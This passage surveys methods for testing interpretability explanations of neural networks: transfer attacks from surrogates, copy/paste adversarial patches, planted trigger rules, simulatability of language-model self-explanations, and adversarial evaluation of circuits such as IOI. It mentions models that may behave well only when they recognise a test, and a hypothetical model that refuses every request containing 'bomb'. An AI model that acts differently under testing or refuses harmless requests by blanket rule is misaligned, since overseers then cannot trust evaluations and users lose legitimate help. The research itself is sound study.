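The choice of attack also matters. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with tests for stolen networks. Many of these tests classify a network as a copy if it gives the same unusual answers as the original on a special set of inputs. Liu and colleagues filled the set with adversarial examples that transfer widely, and the tests then flagged independent networks as stolen. In realistic settings, this worked against every test they tried and against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. Someone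 who tries several attacks on a surrogate and reports only the one that transfers best could mislead themselves in the same way.

Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. *Model Mimic Attack* (Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues, 2024) proves that someone who keeps retraining a student on more of the teacher's answers will find an attack that works on the teacher after a finite number of rounds, provided the student has enough capacity. A success at the end of such a search is therefore expected, and is informative only alongside the number of failures before it.

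### Which comparisons to make

Different comparisons rule out different explanations for a success.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random changes of equal size | Any change this large would fool the original |
| Changes derived from a classifier trained only on the data | The attack needed no information from the original |
| Changes derived from a surrogate of an independently trained network | Any network trained this way would have led to the same attack |
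| Networks with a planted difference | The surrogate only captures what similar networks have in common |
| The same procedure on an untrained network | The procedure succeeds regardless of what the network has learned |
| Changes that should have no effect according to the surrogate | The original fails on any unusual input |

Random changes are the easiest baseline to beat. They should match the attack in size as well as in the number of directions, because removing ten random directions barely changes a digit image, while removing the ten patterns in the projection attack may change it much more.

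A baseline that uses only the data can outscore methods meant to explain the model. Pereira and colleagues tested their explanations on six artificial graphs where the important points were known. They also tested a baseline that ranked points by how closely they were connected, without using the original or the surrogate. It scored between 90.4% and 99.9%, better than every explanation method they had tested on the main type of network, including their own. Good scores on those graphs are therefore weak evidence that a method's explanations reflect anything about the network.

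Surrogates of independently trained networks address the main objection most directly. The networks should match the original in architecture, pretraining and data, which all affect transfer. This is very expensive for a large model because it means training the whole model again, ideally many times.

An easier option is to plant a difference by taking a network and training a second version to follow an extra rule, like the house-number classifier that answers "9" whenever an image contains a small black diamond. Researchers then fit a surrogate to each version. Only the surrogate of the altered version should predict that adding a diamond changes the answer to 9. Since nothing in the ordinary data suggests that rule, a correct prediction must come from the network itself. But a surrogate that finds a planted rule may still miss rules that the network learned on its own, which could be less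 clear-cut.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for comparisons with untrained networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that appeared to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some regions passed by chance.

The paper demonstrates a similar problem with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But the paper also ran probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the trained model's middle layers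 did significantly better. Much of that information is already in the words themselves and remains after passing through random layers.

The equivalent for a fooling test is to fit a surrogate to an untrained network, derive an attack from it and count how many of the network's answers change. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because an untrained network is already mostly wrong. A high count would mean that a similar result on the trained network is no evidence about what that network has learned, such as whether it recognises a 5 by its top stroke. The surrogate could still be right, since an untrained network is also sensitive to some input directions, and a good surrogate should find them.

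Changes that the surrogate predicts will have no effect are useful tests because a correct explanation also has to identify what doesn't matter. If these changes fool the original as often as equally large changes designed to fool it, the original may just be fragile. The most informative changes are those where the surrogate and its rivals disagree, for example where the surrogate predicts a new answer and a classifier trained only on the data predicts no change. If the original gives the new answer, that result is much more likely under the surrogate's explanation than under the rival's, so the likelihood ratio is large.

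Even a success that survives all these comparisons concerns only the original's responses, not its internal steps. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),\qquad \tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot\big(Q^{-1}\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the network's internal activity, $w$ turns it into an output, and $Q$ rearranges the activity in a way that $w$ compensates for. Any change to the input affects both networks identically, but a change to the internal activity usually does not. If $Q$ swaps two units and $f$'s output depends only on the first, then raising the first unit changes $f$'s output but not $\tilde f$'s. For a random rotation of 512 units, an attack designed for one network has on average about 3.5% as large an effect on the other, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way. In the ten real networks, too,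 attacks on internal layers transferred much less well than attacks on the images.

### When the attack fails

An attack can fail on the original for reasons other than a poor surrogate. For example, it may not have fooled the surrogate either. Many attacks follow the gradient, meaning they repeatedly change the input in whichever direction lowers the margin fastest. In a decision tree the gradient is zero almost everywhere, because the output changes only in jumps, so these attacks have no direction to follow. Mamede and colleagues checked for this kind of problem before measuring transfer, and found that their attacks succeeded on an average of more than 99% of images on the network they were built for.

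Gradients can mislead even if the surrogate is very accurate. If $g(x)=f(x)+0.01\sin(1000x)$, the two functions never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. A small step that follows the slope of $g$ may only be following the sine term. A change that takes the surrogate's margin below −0.01 will still fool the original, because the guarantee depends on the functions' values, not their slopes.

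The original may also respond exactly as predicted without changing its answer. Suppose a change lowers both margins by 3, taking the surrogate from 2 to −1 and the original from 8 to 5. The attack fails, even though the surrogate predicted the size of the effect exactly. Probabilities can also hide the effect because they saturate near 0 and 1. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 8 to 5 lowers the probability of the correct class only from 99.97% to 99.3%. Comparing changes in the scores is therefore better.

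Another possibility is that the original has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy the input, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. Someone who tested only $A$ might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Similarly, deleting "awful" from a film review may not change a classifier's answer if the review also contains "dreadful". Removing both at once would reveal the effect.

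Some attacks fail to transfer because of the method used. In the experiments on deepfake detectors, the same pairs of networks showed much less transfer with AutoAttack than with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also tried attacks from a whole pool of networks, and on average at least one got past a detector for 64% of images, even though they had excluded networks with the detector's architecture or its full set of manipulated training images. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence of the original's robustness, and another attack from the same surrogate might have worked.

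A failure also doesn't prove that a surrogate learned nothing from the original. When Lukas and colleagues combined distillation with adversarial training, only 15% of their examples worked on the copies, although the copies were as accurate as the original on ordinary images. The copies had learned from the original's answers but responded differently to small, deliberate changes. That difference is a defect if the surrogate is meant to explain how the original responds to such changes.

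Finally, the altered input may lie outside the range the surrogate was meant to cover. The quadratic fit to a ReLU unit is badly wrong at −6, but that doesn't count against a claim that covers only −2.5 to 2.5. The range has to be fixed before the test, or every failure can be excused afterwards. With a fixed range and a stated $\varepsilon$, a single failure can disprove the claim. For example, a claim that the margins differ by at most 0.3 in some region is false if an input there gives the surrogate a margin of −0.5 while the original still answers correctly.

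## Can someone who has read an explanation predict what will change the model's answer?

A surrogate such as a linear formula can compute a prediction directly from the altered image. When the explanation is in words, such as "the network takes coloured balls as a sign of a fly", a reader has to work out what it implies for a new input. A test therefore measures the reader as well as the explanation, and a correct prediction may come mostly from what the reader already knew.

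### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

For image classifiers, researchers have run this test with copy/paste attacks. They use an interpretability tool to find an object that the network seems to associate with a class, then paste a photograph of that object into another photograph and check whether the network's answer changes as expected. Shan Carter and colleagues made such attacks in 2019. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, added a way to look for objects that change the network's answer from one chosen class to another. Unlike the masks calculated from a bilinear network's weights, these attacks require a person who can name what the tool has found.

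One of their examples used ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and aimed to make it mistake bees for flies. They began by training a small square patch to paste into photographs of bees. A patch trained pixel by pixel works, but it looks like noise. They therefore adjusted the internal activity of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, and used its output as the patch. The training looks for the adjustment $\delta$ that minimises

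$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,\text{fly}\big)+R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of a bee, and $A$ pastes the patch into it at a random position $l$ after a random distortion $t$, such as a blur or a rotation. $C$ is the classifier, $L$ is large when the classifier gives "fly" a low probability, and $R$ penalises speckled patterns. Averaging over many photographs and positions keeps the patch from depending on the quirks of one image.

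The resulting patches contained coloured circles, which led to the hypothesis that adding colourful balls to an image of a bee would make the network classify it as a fly. But the patches might have worked because of a pattern that people don't notice, so Casper and colleagues looked for an ordinary object with coloured circles and chose a traffic light. The network classified a photograph of a bee as a bee with 55% confidence, but after they pasted in the traffic light, it classified the photograph as a fly with 97% confidence. Nobody had optimised the image of the traffic light to fool the network, so a hidden pattern in the patch cannot explain this result.

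The result is less impressive as a measure of how well people can predict the network. Casper and colleagues could try up to ten natural objects for this attack. If each had a 10% chance of working by luck, at least one of ten would work about 65% of the time. They pasted the chosen object into 50 photographs and showed the six in which the network's confidence in "fly" rose the most. The average confidences they report cover only those six. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They did not compare the chosen object with unrelated objects pasted into the same photographs of bees.

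They compared their patches with the output of another tool, which generates the images that the network rates most strongly as flies. Those images showed little sign of traffic lights. The association may therefore hold only when the picture already contains a bee, in which case images generated for flies alone would not reveal it.

### Automating the search

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, replaced the person with a program, SNAFUE. It makes ten synthetic patches for a pair of classes, then compares the network's internal activity on them with its activity on 265,457 natural images. It takes the 300 most similar images, leaving out any that the network might place in the target class. It pastes each one into 50 photographs and keeps the ten images that most raise the network's confidence in the target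 class.

The program found working patches for all nine successful attacks that earlier researchers had published for this set of classes. Casper and colleagues then ran it on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. They scored each patch by how much it increased the share of photographs that the network assigned to the target class. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% scored at least 50%. The best patch reached that score for 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or about 19%. As a control, they pasted in pieces cut from real photographs of the target class, screened to the same extent, and 10.4% of those succeeded. A control with 300 random images per pair would have shown more directly whether the synthetic patches were a useful guide.

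Results were much weaker for classes that look nothing alike. Of the program's patches meant to make the network misclassify clothing as traffic-related objects, only one in 1,000 reached 50%.

Some of the successes are easy to put into words, such as that the model labels an envelope with a cat on it as a carton. But a person infers that rule from the pictures only after the program has found that they work. To test the rule as an explanation, someone would have to choose new pictures of cats and predict the model's answer.

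Later studies gave human readers a larger role. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 known triggers in a network and scored interpretability tools by whether they helped people find them. According to a follow-up, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), crowdworkers had picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. *Adversarial Doodles* (2023) looked for attacks that people can draw by hand and describe. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) returned to automation, with a method that reads misleading cues from the neurons of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If "elephant" counts towards "dog", a language model describes a scene with a cat and an elephant, an image generator draws it, and the image is used to test whether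 CLIP mistakes the cat for a dog.

### What the reader already knows

Language models can answer questions about themselves, so studies of them often use the model's own explanations. Researchers call how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers its simulatability. To measure it, they show a reader a question, the model's answer and an explanation, then ask the reader to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

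Readers can often predict whether a change to the input will change a model's answer without reading its explanation. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, most readers would guess that it will predict the same for a patient one year older. Readers' own knowledge can also mislead them. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

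An explanation's effect can be measured by comparing how accurately readers predict the model's answers with and without it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal made this comparison with human readers, and noted that no earlier study had isolated the effect of explanations this way. People's ratings of an explanation did not appear to predict how much it helped them. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. Afterwards they predicted its answers only slightly better than chance, and explanations did not help. This was true even of linear models, which people usually regard as easy to interpret.

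### Models that explain their own decisions

A larger study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), was more encouraging. It compares a model's explanation of itself to LIME's linear formula, since both are simple stand-ins that should predict what the model does near a given input. The study tested 18 language models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions. The questions had two possible answers and came from seven data sets, on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee will resign. For most of them, the changed question described another real case that differed in at most two features.

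The readers were five other language models. Without the explanation, a reader still saw the original question, the model's answer and the changed question. Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the readers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. That is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 34.7%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the readers' errors. Across all the models, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%.

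Part of this gain came from readers wrongly predicting a change less often. When the model's answer stayed the same, they made this error in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Any text that defends the original answer might have that effect, whether or not it gives the model's real reasons. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced the explanations with ones written by a different family's model that had given the same answer.

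| Family of the model | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the improvement is not evidence about one particular model. The explanations could still be true, because two models may well weigh a patient's age in the same way.

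*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions about short passages of text. Reading the step-by-step reasoning of Llama-3-8B raised a reader's accuracy at predicting that model's answers by 24.0 points, and at predicting two other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned the office in the follow-up question, which helps a reader predict the answer but is information about the passage rather than the model.

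The same study shows that accuracy depends on how the explanation is presented. Hong and Roth used a method related to LIME to find which parts of the passage had most influenced the answer. For Llama-3-8B, telling the reader the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 16.9 points, while telling them the most influential word lowered it by 0.3 points. A prediction can therefore fail because the explanation, though correct, gave the reader too little information.

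### Explaining odd behaviour

The heart-disease questions have a short list of features, any of which the explanation can mention. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) attempts the harder task of explaining strange things that models do in ordinary conversations. The paper's system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model picks out unexpected behaviour. CHIVE then edits the prompt and collects new responses to see which edits change the behaviour.

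In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

$$\text{randomNum}(\text{max},\text{min})=\lfloor \text{random}\times \text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}.$$

"Random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference. The names "max" and "min" apparently caused the error.

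Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it shifted the rate by at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss by common sense, because the investigator thought them plausible enough to test.

Karvonen and colleagues gave these claims to a reader, Claude Opus 4.8, along with the conversation, and tested whether three tools that read a model's internal activity helped it tell true claims from false ones. An activation oracle answers questions about the activity, and a natural-language autoencoder describes it in sentences. A sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder, breaks the activity into a few labelled features. The reader could not run the edited prompts, since that would have revealed the answer. The scores below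 are for 1,294 claims about Gemma and include results for two other readers. Each score is the probability that the reader rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
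| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two clearly lowered Gemini's score. A score of 0.81 would have looked like a success for the tools without the first column for comparison.

The tools influenced the reader's predictions but did not reliably improve them. In one conversation, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function. Changing that default eliminated the behaviour. The reader had predicted that it would not matter, because the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers and the reader inferred that Gemma had thought of one. The descriptions usually covered both the edited detail and the behaviour,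 but they almost never linked the two. Only three of 479 true claims came with a description that explicitly named the cause.

These tools did better in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or a quirk. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted quirk stands out because it brings in ideas that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually a detail of the prompt. The planted triggers in the image benchmark may also be easier to detect than the causes of natural mistakes.

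The models' own explanations did not help either when Karvonen and colleagues tried those of Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on five readers. When the researchers trained the models on CHIVE's findings to explain themselves better, the new explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

Mayne and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and measured an NSG of 29%. Model size therefore cannot explain the difference, although Karvonen and colleagues ran the model without step-by-step reasoning. They think the task is the more likely reason. A model that predicts heart disease from a list of symptoms can name the symptoms that usually matter, but a model may not detect that variable names caused it to misread a function, and CHIVE selects for surprises of this kind.

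### When the readers are people

Both studies used language models as readers. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) also asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct answers out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

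People did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct guess. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. A language model given the same questions agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, so explanations that improve a language model's predictions may not improve people's.

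### Is better prediction enough?

One reply to these doubts is that users want to know what a model will do, so an explanation succeeds if it helps them predict that. *Self-CTRL* (2026) adopts this view and gives the example of a model that reports refusing all requests containing the word "bomb" and no others. That is a bad policy, but if the report is accurate, an auditor can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer. Mayne and colleagues likewise argue that people value explanations mainly for showing how a model behaves on inputs similar to a given one.

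Explanations that remove a third of a reader's errors are valuable for predicting a model's answers, even if another model could have written ones that were nearly as useful. But users can't learn from an average gain when to trust an explanation. For 6% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model, all five of Mayne and colleagues' readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

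The reply is also weakest for the questions where explanations are most valuable, which are those that nobody can settle by running the model on a changed prompt. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run it doesn't need to predict its answer. But running it can't settle, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test. An auditor asking that needs to know what this particular model did, so a plausible account that would fit most models equally well is of little use.

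## Where do simplified models and circuits part from the original?

Researchers can run some surrogates alongside the original model and look for inputs on which the two disagree. They have done this for language models with copies of a network in which one part is simplified, and with circuits, which they run by ablating everything outside a chosen set of components.

### Nested brackets

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to close brackets. The network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. After "([]", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". There were 20 bracket types, and the 200,000 training sentences had brackets nested up to ten deep. The test sets differed from the training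 data in increasingly demanding ways.

| Test set | What is new | Original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The bracket types, but not the pattern of opening and closing | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Deeper nesting, up to 20 levels | About 75% |

An attention head in the second layer does the matching. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list, called a key, for each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three ways. The first uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the few directions in which queries and keys vary most. The second, clustering, replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. They fitted both of these methods to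 1,000 training sentences. The third, one-hot attention, gives all the weight to the best-matching position and needs no data.

The original model's queries and keys had 32 dimensions. A simplified version with only four matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on structures seen in training. On unseen structures, its predictions diverged considerably from the original's, which were still almost always right. Simplifying the model by clustering produced a similar gap between seen and unseen structures.

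The errors suggest why. The queries and keys strongly encode whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and the simplified network often picked a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. A surrogate that used only this odd-or-even information, and always picked the most recent opening bracket that fit, would make no mistakes on sentences nested at most two deep. But in "([{}])", the last bracket must match "(" at depth one, and this surrogate would pick "{" at depth three. A simplification can therefore make no errors on shallow sentences even though it has lost information needed for deeper ones.

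The sentences with seen structures were also short (at most 30 symbols), which might have made them easier to imitate. Friedman and colleagues therefore tested short and long unseen structures separately and found gaps in both.

One-hot attention erred in the other direction, matching the original well everywhere except at unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate. At those depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most weight but still erred because of the weight it gave to others, which one-hot attention removes. Someone relying on this surrogate would overestimate how well the original copes with deep nesting, while someone relying on an eight-dimensional version would underestimate it, because that version often failed at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

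Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on those names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. That head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next, which requires precise matching.

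Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap between the simplified and original models, possibly because the next bracket can often be predicted from the surrounding code. In another experiment, on translating instructions like "turn thrice" into commands, one of the two test sets showed no gap and the other a small one. So unfamiliar inputs reveal a difference only when the right answer depends on something the simplification discarded, which is hard to know in advance.

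### Circuits on their worst inputs

A circuit leaves out far more of the network than a simplified head does. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published one of the best-known circuits, which covers a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". In their account, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

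*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searches for the inputs on which this circuit and two others, the docstring and greater-than circuits, differ most from the full model. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.

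To run a circuit alone, something has to stand in for the parts outside it. Resample ablation uses the values those parts had when the network processed a different sentence, known as the corrupted input. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later components read. If the connection from component $X$ to component $Y$ is outside the circuit, the researchers therefore change what $Y$ reads:

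$$\text{input}_Y\;\to\;\text{input}_Y-X(x)+X(\tilde x),$$

where $x$ is the real sentence and $\tilde x$ the corrupted one. Other components may still receive $X(x)$, if their connections to $X$ belong to the circuit.

For each task, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 real sentences with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence from the model's output to the circuit's for all million pairs. This test is harsher than the original evaluations, in which the paired sentences had more in common, such as the same place and object in the IOI task. The researchers also tested a million pairs matched in the original way.

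| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the model is nearly certain of one word, a divergence of $d$ means the circuit gives that word a probability of about $e^{-d}$. A divergence of 0.59 corresponds to 55%, 5.15 to 0.6%, and 14.64 to less than one in two million.

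Under free pairing, the IOI circuit does badly even on average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this pairing by arguing that the published account gives the place and the object no role, so changing them should do no harm. This is a fair test of the account, but the circuit's discoverers never tested the circuit under those conditions, so the matched pairs are a better check on what they measured. Of the matched IOI pairs, 99% had a divergence below 2.49, but the maximum was 8.83.

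The failures occur on text that looks harmless. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model answered "Stephen", while the circuit confidently answered "Jacob".

### What the worst inputs have in common

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI sentences involved romantic objects. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when someone gives a kiss or a necklace. Six of the ten worst freely paired examples involve one of these objects, and the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball.

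In all ten of those examples, the right answer is also a name usually given to women, and the names in the corrupted sentence are usually given to men. Gender might explain some of these failures, but it doesn't explain the ten worst matched examples the paper lists, where the right answer is more often a man's name. Eight of those ten involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the data set.

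The more recent *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the idea. The team added missing heads back to the IOI circuit until it reproduced 137 more of GPT-2's mistakes. Replacing what the added heads read from the object word with what those heads would have read from "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. Contrary to the simple account, the object does influence which name GPT-2 chooses, but the experiment does not show that romance is the relevant property.

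In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit usually output "file", even though that word appeared nowhere in the real input. Parts of the model outside the circuit must have carried the word to the output, so they are not as irrelevant on those inputs as the circuit implies.

The greater-than circuit had no such failures. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the model's. In those pairs, the real sentence had a late year, such as 1694, and the corrupted sentence had an early one, such as 1601. The two sentences then have very different ranges of possible answers, so a larger divergence is unsurprising.

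### How many inputs to sample

The largest divergence in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, but a sample can give an upper bound on a high percentile. With 59 independent pairs, the chance that every divergence falls below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, so the largest of the 59 divergences is an upper bound for the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version. Sort $n$ independent values, and use the one at rank $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil$ as the upper bound for percentile $p$, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The bound is correct with probability

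$$F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n\rceil-1;\;n,\,p\big).$$

Here $F_{\mathrm{Binom}}$ is the probability that at most that many of the $n$ values come from the lowest fraction $p$ of the distribution. For a network of any size, 1,049 samples are enough for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.5 percentage points and 95% confidence, and 31,236 are enough for the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.05 percentage points and 99.9% confidence.

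Their million pairs reuse the same 1,000 real and 1,000 corrupted sentences, so the pairs are not independent. They suggest cautiously treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

The result doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% can be, and it applies only to inputs like those in the sample. The IOI sentences used only eight possible objects, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what would happen if Mary planned to give someone an object outside that set, such as an atomic bomb.

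### A circuit that outperformed its own model

Another way to find disagreements is to use the explanation to predict where the model will fail. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for IOI in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). If GPT-2 suppresses repeated names, a prompt that repeats both names should leave it without a clear answer. They therefore inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt. In a third version, "Mary" appeared three times and "John" twice, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name should choose "John".

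With both names repeated, GPT-2 still favored "Mary" over "John" by about 89% to 11%, contrary to the prediction that it would fail. The circuit did even better. The table shows how much higher each scored the right name than the wrong one, averaged over 200 prompts per version.

| Prompt | GPT-2 | Circuit | Circuit divided by GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
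| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the way researchers test it. The heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", because the published circuit leaves out the paths from every other word. During the test, average values replace whatever those paths would have carried. The heads therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated too, and the circuit always suppresses "John" because the test setup has, in effect, already marked it as the wrong name.

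Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits for the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads with 10 or 20 extra connections, most of which did for "Mary" what the old ones did for "John". The new circuits had 77% and 78% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, since the model reuses all of its heads. That may be true of the heads, but the original circuit still misrepresents how GPT-2 responds to a repeated "Mary".

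It is a defect in an explanation to correct the original model's mistakes, as with TREPAN's decision tree. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuits that reached 95% accuracy on photographs where the full network reached 78%. The circuits must therefore disagree with the network on at least 17% of the photographs.

### Mistakes that circuits leave out

The same problem occurs on ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested IOI circuits separately on prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly and prompts that it answered incorrectly. Four circuits, one found by hand and three by algorithms, agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

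An overall agreement score would not show this, because GPT-2 chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. Wang and colleagues' circuit agreed with GPT-2 on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always gave the right name would have agreed on 99.1% without explaining anything about GPT-2.

Errors may be harder to reproduce simply because they are often close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. For IOI, the gap remained with every circuit they tested, though it shrank considerably in some other tasks. All three algorithms select circuits that match GPT-2's full output, including its mistakes, so they do not favour right answers by design.

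Adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Circuits with random additions of a similar kind reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so circuit size alone does not explain the improvement. Much of what the original circuit lacked could therefore be identified, but finding it took a search aimed at the model's mistakes.

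### Different versions of one task

A circuit may also fail on new inputs because the model handles them differently. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter. They extracted a circuit for each version from GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then tested it on the other versions. Of 136 pairs of versions, there were 43 in which each circuit worked on the other version, 86 in which only one did, and 7 in which neither did.

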